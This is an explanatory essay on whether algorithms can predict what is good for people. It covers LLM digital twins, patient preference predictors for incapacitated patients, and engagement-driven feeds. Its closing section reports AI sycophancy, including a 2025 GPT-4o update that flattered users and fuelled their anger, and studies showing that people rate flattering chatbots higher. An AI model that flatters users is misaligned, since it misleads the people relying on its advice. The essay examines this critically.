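The figures 0.86 and 0.20 measure different things, so the contrast between them is less dramatic than it looks. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and checked whether people who gave high answers had twins that also gave high answers. For their personality figures, Park and colleagues compared the five traits within one person. Those figures show whether the simulation gave Ruth higher scores on the traits where she scored herself higher, but not how well it ranked her against other nurses.

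Correlations across questions are usually higher, because some questions get high answers from almost everyone. Suppose Ruth and her colleague Sam each rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a model predicts the same ratings for both.

| Statement | Ruth | Sam | Model's answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I care about my patients" | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| "Our paperwork is well designed" | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| "I would like to run a ward" | 5 | 4 | 4 |

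Across the three questions, the model's ratings have a correlation of 0.99 with Ruth's and 0.98 with Sam's, but they don't distinguish Ruth from Sam at all. They reflect a general pattern, that nurses care about patients and dislike paperwork. The high correlations therefore don't help an adviser decide which of the two should apply for the ward job.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested several newer models on Twin-2K-500. Correlations across the questions within a task were medium to large, while most correlations across people were below 0.30. For about half of the tasks, the correlations across people were no better than chance.

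A twin can also get better at ranking people without predicting their answers more accurately. If its ratings are all one point too high, for example, they still put everyone in the right order. Peng and colleagues use this to explain how the full set of answers could improve the twins' correlation with people but not their accuracy.

### Twins that resemble each other

The Columbia twins differed from one another less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers were on average 0.25 away from those of the person it represented. They were only 0.18 away from the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no information about the person, and 0.13 away from its answers based on demographics. So Ruth's twin would answer more like the model's stereotype of someone of her age, sex, income and politics than like Ruth.

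The twins also did worse on questions where people want to look good, and tended to give the more respectable answer. This is a serious weakness in an adviser. Ruth might tell people that she wants the ward job to help patients, but not that she mainly wants to impress her father.

More complete self-reports can reduce these problems, at least for some questions. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with a generic model on 200 of their participants. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic model 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

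Comparing only averages can't show how well each digital twin predicts its own person's answers, because the average answer to each question would stay the same if researchers randomly reassigned the twins' answers to different people. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), Wang, Hunt and colleagues reconstructed 12 experiments with Twin-2K-500 and found that twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differed from the average. A low average error can hide the same problem. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), researchers had models fill in personality questionnaires based on people's writing, and many models produced near-typical scores no matter whom they were imitating.

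### The part that is specific to Ruth

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured how much individual information the twins had missed. Suppose nurses rate their interest in running a ward at 4 out of 10 on average, and Ruth rates hers at 8. A model that predicts 4 for every nurse will often be close, but it will miss the four points between Ruth and the average. Some of that difference may be a slip she wouldn't repeat, and some may come from a habit of rating everything highly. The rest is specific to Ruth and this question, which is what someone advising her about the job would most want to know.

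The researchers separated these parts using questions that people in Twin-2K-500 had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in how people differed from the average answer was stable, and roughly nine-tenths of that stable part was specific to the person and the question. People's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of this specific part, while the twins captured about 10%.

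This explains how the original twins could seem so accurate. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the accuracy test, the twins scored 89.0% of people's own consistency, but predicting the average answer for everyone scored 92.6%. The average also beat the language model in the three other datasets they examined. The twins did contain a little personal information, since their link with people's individual differences almost vanished when the researchers reassigned the twins' predictions to other people in one of those datasets.

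Fine-tuning made the twins' answers more varied, but often in the wrong directions. After Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers, the spread of its predictions in the new studies came much closer to the spread of real answers. However, Ahn and colleagues found that it captured less than half as much of what was specific to each person and question as it had before fine-tuning.

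### When a simulation does well

The Stanford and Columbia results may seem to conflict. The Stanford simulation, when given interviews and surveys, beats guessing the most common answer by 13.5 points on the General Social Survey, while the Columbia twins barely improve on predictions from demographics. A better model can't be the main explanation, because even GPT-4o beat that baseline by nine points when given the Stanford interviews and surveys, and newer models didn't make the Columbia twins much more accurate.

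The more likely explanation is how closely the information matched the questions. Many items on the General Social Survey are related, so knowing someone's view on one moral or political issue helps a lot in predicting their view on another. In the Stanford study, people's other questionnaire answers stated or implied the answer to more than half of the questions. The Columbia team asked about new situations that often had little connection with anything in the twin's records. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within Twin-2K-500. The twins captured about a quarter of the stable part of people's answers that was specific to each person and question on ten questions about support for certain policies, but less than 1% of it on 29 other questions.

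Evidence from Germany fits this explanation too. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a national survey that had asked each person hundreds of questions about work, family, money and daily life. They tested the twins on 183 other questions from the survey. The best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the Columbia figure. The twins did better when the model had people's original answers than when it had a summary written as a story, which suggests the details matter.

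Ruth's assistant would therefore predict her answers well on some subjects and poorly on others. Her eight years of messages probably contain plenty about night shifts, difficult managers and what she likes about nursing. But if the clinic job meant moving to a village, and she had never written about living in one, the assistant might answer as most women of her age and background would, and sound as confident as it does about nursing.

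Some people may also be easier to simulate than others. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) used people's answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones, and found no large differences by gender, age group or household stage. Part of any gap may arise because some people answer less consistently than others. In the study by Park and colleagues, the accuracy of simulations based on interviews and surveys differed by 5.2 points between the easiest and hardest political groups to predict, and the consistency of people's own answers differed by the same amount.

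### Choosing between whole lives

Most survey questions have little to do with what is good for the person answering. The questions in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) come closer. The researchers showed a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described work, family, friendships, hobbies and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They then gave GPT-5.4 the same choices.

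Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same life about 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, matching it about 66% of the time when it answered at once and 68% when it reasoned first. But people's own earlier choices were a better guide than the model, since people who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice 74% of the time.

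To explain these figures, the researchers estimated that people behaved as if they answered at random 30% of the time. After allowing for this, they estimated that an average of 80% of people preferred the same life in each pair. GPT-5.4 picked the life most Americans preferred in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered at once, and 92% when it reasoned first.

Because some answers are random, even a model that always picked the majority's preference would match people's choices only about 71% of the time, compared with 74% for their own earlier choices. To do better, it would need to identify the people who disagree with the majority. By the same estimates, a model that always picked each person's own settled preference would match their choices about 85% of the time.

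Even with personal information, GPT-5.4 didn't predict people's answers as well as their own earlier answers did. The researchers tried adding each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then their answers to eight questions about things like work, money, risk and living a long time. Neither made a meaningful difference. The researchers warn against concluding that language models know our preferences better than we do, and write that revealing the preferences of specific individuals "lies beyond what we can establish".

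Eight questions give a model little information about a person, and a two-hour interview or years of messages might improve its predictions. Without more information like this, asking GPT-5.4 again is unlikely to help anyone in the minority, because the model was far more consistent than the people in the study. When it reasoned first, it repeated its own choice about 94% of the time.

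## Can an algorithm tell what an incapacitated patient would want?

Unlike Ruth, who can tell her assistant that it is wrong about the clinic, a patient in a coma can't correct anyone, so somebody else has to judge for them. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when a key medical decision has to be made. Doctors then turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. Researchers were measuring how accurately surrogates judge long before language models existed, so we can compare an algorithm's accuracy with theirs.

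### What the patient would choose and what is best for them

Surrogates use two main standards. Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would choose if they could still decide. Best interests means choosing what is best for the patient. According to Funer and Hempeler, surrogates should first follow any wishes the patient expressed beforehand, ideally in an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments someone would want. Without such wishes, they should use substituted judgment, and turn to best interests only when nobody knows enough about the patient's values.

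*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should make the same decision. Only the factual question bears on who knows best.

The two standards often recommend the same treatment. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) points out that people's preferences are strong evidence of what is good for them, and on some views are part of it. But the standards can conflict. Suppose a man would refuse months of treatment to spare his family the cost, although with it he would recover and enjoy many more years. Substituted judgment favours withholding the treatment and best interests favours giving it, so correctly predicting his refusal wouldn't settle what was good for him.

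Most proposed algorithms are meant for substituted judgment, but *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predicted preferences in best-interests decisions too.

### How well relatives predict

Since researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what they want, they study people who can still decide. In one study, researchers asked patients to imagine that a stroke had left them in a coma, on a breathing machine, and unlikely to wake up. The patients said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped. In studies like this, a relative separately predicts the patient's answer, and the researchers count how often the prediction is correct.

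*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combined 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't improve their accuracy.

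Patients expect much more. In an early study, *Substituted judgment*, about nine in ten chronically ill elderly patients expected their doctors to represent their wishes accurately, and nearly as many expected it of their families.

*Family decision making at end of life*, a review of 51 studies, found that surrogates were more accurate in extreme scenarios. Their mistakes may also lean toward prolonging life. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, report that families often try to prolong a patient's life because of unrealistic hopes, religious beliefs or guilt, even when the patient wouldn't have wanted it.

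Surrogates in the review scored 68%, while a coin toss would match a yes-or-no answer 50% of the time. Some later papers make surrogates sound worse than this. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) says that their accuracy "seems to hover around chance". Elsewhere, it says that they do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is right. Surrogates may do that poorly on the hardest decisions, but the review doesn't support the claim about surrogates in general.

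Beating a coin toss shows very little when most patients want the same thing. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they wouldn't want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Someone who had never met the patient could therefore be right 75% of the time by always predicting refusal.

Researchers sometimes allow for this with a statistic called kappa. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

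κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An accuracy of 68% can reflect a fair amount of knowledge about individual patients or very little, depending on how evenly patients' choices are split. If patients are evenly split and surrogates say yes and no equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 68% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.36. If 75% of patients refuse treatment and surrogates predict refusal 75% of the time, chance agreement rises to 62.5%, and the same accuracy gives a kappa of only 0.15.

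### Predicting from what other patients want

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, who also wrote the review, examined how well someone could predict a patient's wishes while knowing nothing about the patient. They used opinion surveys to write a simple rule, which predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of leaving them able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it.

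They tested the rule on the scenarios from the earlier studies that contained enough information to apply it. The rule matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because many of these scenarios were easier ones about the patient's current health or familiar situations such as a coma.

A rule that treats every patient alike had been as accurate overall as people who had often known the patient for decades. But relatives may still know things about the individual that the rule misses, since the two may have been right about different patients. For example, a daughter might be able to tell that her father is one of the minority who would want treatment in a coma, whom the rule would get wrong. We can't tell from overall accuracy how often this happens.

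The rule was a rough version of what became the Patient Preference Predictor, which the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in full in 2014. It would work in four steps:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people about which treatments they would want in various medical situations. They also record things like age, gender, religion, education, attitudes and experience of illness.
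2. A statistical model finds which characteristics go with which preferences.
3. When a patient loses capacity, a doctor enters the patient's characteristics and medical situation.
4. The model estimates how likely the patient is to want the treatment. For example, it might report that 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working patient preference predictor built with machine learning. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third used more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's answers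 better than those people's partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

Strikingly, even the demographic model beat people's partners. But it may not have learned much about individuals. If most participants gave the same answer about resuscitation, always predicting that answer might have scored nearly as well. The study also covered only resuscitation, and the model might do worse at predicting views on dialysis or feeding tubes.

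Epocrates' *Patient preferences vary widely with clues by age and sex* (2026), a summary of a large patient survey for doctors, concludes that demographic patterns can suggest where to begin a conversation about treatment, but that people vary too much for a doctor to skip that conversation.

### Adapting a language model to one patient

Critics of the population predictor objected that it would judge patients by the groups they belong to. Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, which would learn from the patient's own words.

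Developers would first collect material by or about the patient, ideally with the patient's advance permission. This could include emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires about treatment. They would then fine-tune a language model on it, training longer on the most medically relevant parts. When the patient lost capacity, doctors and relatives could ask the model which treatment the patient would probably want, how strongly, and how much say the patient would want the family to have.

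The paper illustrates this with a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue artificial feeding. A population predictor might indicate that most young women with a similar background would refuse it, while a P4 might detect signs in her own writing that she would have wanted it.

The P4 has not been tested on patients who have lost capacity. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they haven't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

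Some related work gives early hints. An early prototype at the National University of Singapore agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, according to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. NUS doesn't say how many people took part, or whether they gave their own answers before seeing the system's. If they didn't, some may have just agreed with its suggestions. This version learns from people's responses to medical scenarios, which should be much more informative than old emails. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, reviewers rated a language model's advice for simulated patients 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. That tests whether a model can apply values already written down, which is easier than discovering them.

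Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by the simulations by Park and colleagues, which they describe as about 85% accurate. They argue that a P4 with that accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is measured relative to how consistently people gave the same answers when asked again. In the earlier analysis that Earp and colleagues cite, the simulations matched about 69% of people's survey answers, which is close to the surrogates' 68%. These two figures aren't strictly comparable either, because many of the survey questions had more than two options.

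### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that the P4 is unnecessary when a patient's records contain evidence about what they would want, because the family and doctors would do better to look at that evidence directly. If the records contain no such evidence, the paper argues, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training, which makes it unhelpful.

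Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. With life support she might survive, but she would be completely paralysed. Suppose that a month earlier Alice had written to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A P4 might correctly answer that she would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from the original message, including how recent it was and whether she was serious, because fine-tuning strips out such context. Now suppose Alice had never written anything relevant. The P4 might still answer that she wants to stay on life support, and her family could not tell that this was a guess.

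The evidence might also conflict. In another version, Alice has belonged for most of her life to a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin, and she has often repeated its view to her family, but she recently confided her doubts to a friend. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to favour whatever Alice wrote most often, even if she no longer believed it. Giving extra weight to private messages wouldn't solve this, since she expressed both views in private.

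Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find the patient's relevant statements on both sides and quote them word for word, with dates and sources. The family and doctors would then decide what the statements meant.

The 2026 defence of the P4 appeared a month before Marchegiani's paper but discusses some of the same problems. One is that the model's predictions may default to the views most common in its general training. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly the patient's own material influences the model. Such adjustments won't help if the material contains nothing relevant. They also suggest that a P4's predictions could come with reasons, such as a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate after a stroke. But a family that has the email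 hardly needs the prediction, so this example supports Marchegiani.

Her argument is weaker when the evidence is indirect. Suppose Ruth has a severe stroke and has never written about life support. Her messages show that she hated needing help to dress after breaking her wrist, that she made weekly visits to an aunt on a ventilator and thought her aunt's life was still worth living, and that she has become more religious since her father died. A search tool could find all of this, but somebody would still have to work out what it implied about Ruth's wishes.

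With Marchegiani's tool, Ruth's relatives and doctors would use the messages it found to judge what she would want. In the review, relatives were wrong about a third of the time, and having discussed the patient's preferences didn't make them more accurate. Seeing Ruth's exact words might help more than remembering a conversation, but a model might be better at combining dozens of weak clues. The model wouldn't have to be fine-tuned on her messages. It could read the ones the search tool had found, with their dates, and make a prediction that her family could check against the quotations. Researchers could give relatives and a model the same messages from people who can still speak for themselves, and see which better predicted those people's answers.

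"Unhelpful" is also too strong if the aim is only to predict correctly. Marchegiani wants predictions to rest on the patient's own values because the P4's supporters say this is how it respects autonomy. But three-quarters of people in a national survey wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, and that is useful evidence of what a patient in that state would have chosen, even if the patient never wrote about it.

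Marchegiani's warning that a P4 could mislead people is harder to answer. If the model outputs "I don't want this" in Alice's style, her family may mistake a statistic about strangers for her own wish. This risk is realistic because the Columbia digital twins' answers resembled demographic stereotypes more than the answers of the people they represented.

### When the patient's own answer changes

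All of these methods need a correct answer to predict, but patients' preferences can change. Prince and colleagues cite research indicating that only 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable over time.

Preferences can shift within a single session too. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them by working through five scenarios. Nine changed at least one of their stated preferences. One person lowered the settings for trade-offs involving pain and cost from 5 to 1, explaining that resuscitation would be a burdensome way to prolong life. However, not every change was a change of mind, because some participants used the settings to steer the agent.

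The 70% concerns changes over time, whereas surrogates' 68% comes from comparing a relative's prediction with an answer the patient gave for the same study. The closeness of the two figures is therefore not evidence that relatives know patients' wishes nearly as well as patients do.

How far the 70% figure limits an algorithm depends on why people's answers change. If every change were a random slip on a yes-or-no question, even an algorithm that knew everyone's settled view would match only about 82% of their answers. If every change were a real change of mind, an up-to-date algorithm could in principle score 100%, while an advance directive that was perfectly accurate when written would later be right only 70% of the time.

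This complicates Funer and Hempeler's argument that a wish the patient expressed is better evidence than a prediction. Their argument seems right for a recent wish about the same situation, but it is much less clearly right for a form the patient signed ten years ago, when they were healthy.

Suppose a woman of 60 writes that she would refuse a ventilator. At 68, she has lung disease and says she would accept one. If she loses capacity at 70, her later answer is probably the better guide, partly because healthy people often misjudge what life with an illness would be like. But if she had lost capacity at 61, an algorithm that predicted her change of mind would have contradicted her only recorded answer, and researchers would have counted the prediction as an error.

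Earp and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem about what the algorithm should predict. They say that a P4 should identify treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen differently out of irrational fear or weakness of will. Their example is a patient who would have refused intravenous medication because of a morbid fear of needles. This approach brings substituted judgment closer to best interests, and it seems a better guide to what is good for the patient. But they also propose to test the P4 against the preferences that competent people state in hypothetical scenarios. If the patient with the fear of needles had refused the medication in such a scenario, a P4 that correctly identified his deeper values would fail the test.

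## If a system predicts what someone will choose, does it know what is good for them?

A correct prediction of someone's choice can be a poor guide to what is good for them, as when a patient would refuse medication out of a morbid fear of needles. Smaller cases are common in ordinary life, and they matter for AI because most systems that learn what people want learn it from what people do. A company that recommends videos has records of billions of clicks, but very little evidence of whether people were glad they clicked.

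### The smart pantry

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry never runs out of milk, and it orders samples of new foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist crisps. Before he bought the pantry, he had a rule that he would keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry's records show that he finishes every bag, so it starts ordering large bags, and then more of them. Its predictions are accurate, but he ends up eating far more crisps than he wants to. The manufacturer wants him to enjoy the pantry for years and then buy another one, so it isn't trying to exploit him.

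The paper calls this an inversion problem. The pantry is supposed to serve what its owner values, but it only has data on what he eats, so somebody has to infer his state of mind from his behaviour. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long a sound takes to return, but to work out how far away an object is, they also need the speed of sound in the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. If they have the speed wrong by 3%, every distance will be wrong by 3%, however many measurements they take.

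Another year of eating data would improve the pantry's forecast of how many bags of crisps the owner will finish, but it still wouldn't show whether he loves crisps or just can't stop eating them, because he would finish the bags either way. To tell the difference, the designers need either a theory of how wanting leads to eating or another kind of evidence, such as his own answer when asked.

A system can sometimes work backward from what people choose to what is better for them, if it accounts for the habits that shape their choices. People tend to click on the first few results of a web search even when there are better ones further down. Researchers measured this habit by tracking people's eyes, and search engineers could then allow for it when they interpreted clicks. They wouldn't have learned about it just by collecting more clicks.

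### Two selves and one feed

Three of the same four researchers, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, had already turned the idea into a mathematical model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). The model splits a person into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a far-sighted self, which cares how the whole session turns out. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes straight on to the next one. The far-sighted self decides whether to continue only when the impulsive self isn't interested.

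In a simplified example, Ruth's impulsive self continues after each item with probability 0.9 on feed A and 0.5 on feed B. Her expected session is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 items on A and 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 items on B. Suppose an item is worth 1 to her on A and 3 on B, and the time it takes would be worth 2 elsewhere. Then a session on A is worth 10 × (1 − 2) = −10, and a session on B is worth 2 × (3 − 2) = +2. A platform that ranks the feeds by engagement, measured here by session length, will put A first even if its owners care only about Ruth's welfare, because they can see how long she stays but not what she gets out of it.

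The full model adds two things. People eventually have enough, after which more items are worth nothing to them. The far-sighted self also decides whether to open the feed in the first place, so if Ruth could foresee a loss of 10, she would stay away from A. Let *v* be the average value of an item while she still wants more, and *W* the value of the time it takes. After each item, the chance that she still wants more is *q*. Once she has had enough, *p* is the chance that her impulsive self carries on anyway, which the paper calls the feed's moreishness. If she opens the feed:

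expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers the ones she watches after she has had enough. Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so she wants five items on average.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items she wants | Further items | Session length | Net value to her |
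|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 19 | 24 if she opened it | −9, so she stays away |

As the platform makes the feed harder to stop scrolling, her sessions get longer but she gets less out of them. Once *p* passes about 0.91, she quits. Anyone tracking only her session length would have seen steady improvement until then.

The model also shows how little more data can help. If we swap the two numbers in the feed with *q* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.9, Ruth wants ten items and watches four more. Her average session is still 14 items, but it is worth 16 to her instead of 1. Each session is the sum of two random stretches, and swapping them doesn't change the distribution of session lengths, so the platform couldn't tell the two feeds apart even with a billion recorded session lengths.

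### What people scroll past and what they say they want

Two audits of real platforms suggest that the gap also exists outside the model. In the first, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), 662 American Facebook users shared their screens on a video call. Research assistants recorded the first 60 posts in each user's News Feed, and users rated the posts that came from people, not companies, from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own race an average of 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by other friends. This difference was large enough that same-race friends' posts in the bottom quarter of a user's ratings appeared about as high as other friends' posts in the next quarter up.

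The researchers' explanation is that people scroll almost automatically, and that snap reactions favour people like themselves more than considered choices do. An algorithm that learns from scrolling will pick up that bias. People think harder before adding a friend, so the researchers checked Facebook's friend suggestions for 436 of the users and found no detectable difference by race. They found a similar pattern among 200 users in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims. News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. Friend suggestions again showed no detectable difference, although that sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

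For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded recent activity. Friends of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. So someone who inferred these users' wishes from their reactions would have overestimated how much they wanted to hear from their own group.

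That conclusion depends on users having rated the posts honestly. Some may have hidden a preference for their own race, though when the researchers asked 50 participants what the study was about, none mentioned race. The comparison with friend suggestions is weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked users how familiar each suggested person was, not how much they wanted to add that person.

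The evidence that haste causes the bias is also mixed. In one experiment, 981 people chose films recommended by strangers, whose names researchers had randomly assigned to suggest a race and gender. People favoured recommendations from their own group by 3.1 percentage points when they were rushed and by 1.4 points when they had plenty of time. But in a second experiment, 753 white men showed no significant preference in either condition. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that the feed departs from people's stated wishes than it is for any particular explanation.

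The second audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

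Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks to the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). If the answers followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm's list would be preferred to a random one from the other list about 52% of the time. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the extra time came with very little extra satisfaction. For political tweets, users preferred the latest ones by 0.18 standard deviations, so under the same assumption the algorithm's pick would be preferred about 45% of the time. The political tweets it picked were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

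Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted from Twitter in general, but a misleading one for politics. Each audit compared what people said they wanted with a ranking that relied on their behaviour, and neither measured what was good for them. When the two disagree, at least one must be wrong about what is good for people, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

### Learning to flatter

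Language models have a similar problem, although their developers train them partly on people's approval, which seems more thoughtful than a click. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Suppose Ruth asks two assistants about the hospital job, and one tells her she'll be brilliant while the other reminds her of the midnight messages to her sister. If she and thousands of others give the first kind of answer a thumbs-up slightly more often, training can turn that slight preference into a habit of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy.

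In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and it thinks this and other changes weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The company admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

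An experiment shows why the problem didn't show up in ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those given the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to do things like apologise. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. An experiment in which 804 people read about imaginary conflicts had similar results. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, but their ratings would have favoured the flattering chatbot either way.

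People rewarding flattery is too simple an explanation for why models flatter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence on causes as mostly observational. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgments about AI answers. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gaps in the other two collections were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

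The results are less reassuring for personal advice. When users made unjustified claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values, people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. What an approval rating measures seems to depend a lot on who gives it and how researchers ask for it.

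In the same study, adding a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. The users were invented and the profiles were much shorter than eight years of messages, but the result suggests that the information that helps an assistant predict Ruth's choices may also make it more likely to tell her what she wants to hear.

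### Better evidence than clicks

A defender of these systems can fairly reply that clicks and quick ratings are just the easiest evidence to collect. Platforms can also use surveys, regret, more deliberate behaviour and whether people keep coming back. Each can help with the inversion problem if certain assumptions about people hold.

A company can't survey everyone about everything, but it can ask a sample of users what they want to see, learn which kinds of content people click on without wanting, and correct its predictions for everyone else. If middle-aged customers tend to regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week and teenage athletes don't, an automated pantry can order fewer crisps for the middle-aged customers. This works only if new customers resemble the people in the sample, so it will work worst for those with unusual tastes. It also relies on people knowing what they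 want and being willing to say so.

Asking users about regret can reveal differences between feeds that session lengths don't show. Ruth watched an average of 14 items on both of the feeds with the swapped numbers. If the platform asks how many she wanted to watch, she'll say five for one feed and ten for the other, which reveals how moreish each is. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that platforms shouldn't simply try to minimise regret, because a feed that nobody opens causes none. People can also regret things without good reason. Ruth might feel guilty about an evening of dating shows because she thinks she should have been studying, when she badly needed the rest.

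Another approach is to compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article is fairly automatic, while writing a comment usually takes more deliberation. If people click on celebrity gossip far more than on science but comment on both about equally, the clicks probably exaggerate how much they want gossip. Agan and colleagues suggest using this difference to estimate what people would choose if none of their behaviour were automatic.

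However, the estimate can reverse depending on how automatic we assume each behaviour is. Suppose Ruth's clicks favour gossip over science by 6 points on some scale, and her comments favour it by 4. If commenting is half as automatic as clicking, and the bias grows in proportion to automaticity, removing the bias leaves a preference for gossip of 2 points. If commenting is 80% as automatic, the same behaviour implies a preference for science of 4 points.

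Platforms can also experiment by inserting short breaks into a feed. People who still want more will usually carry on, while people who are only there out of impulse get a chance to leave. A feed that loses many users at every break is probably moreish, meaning that it keeps people there on impulse. A platform can learn more from this than from another month of passive observation, because a break briefly lets people act on their longer-term preferences.

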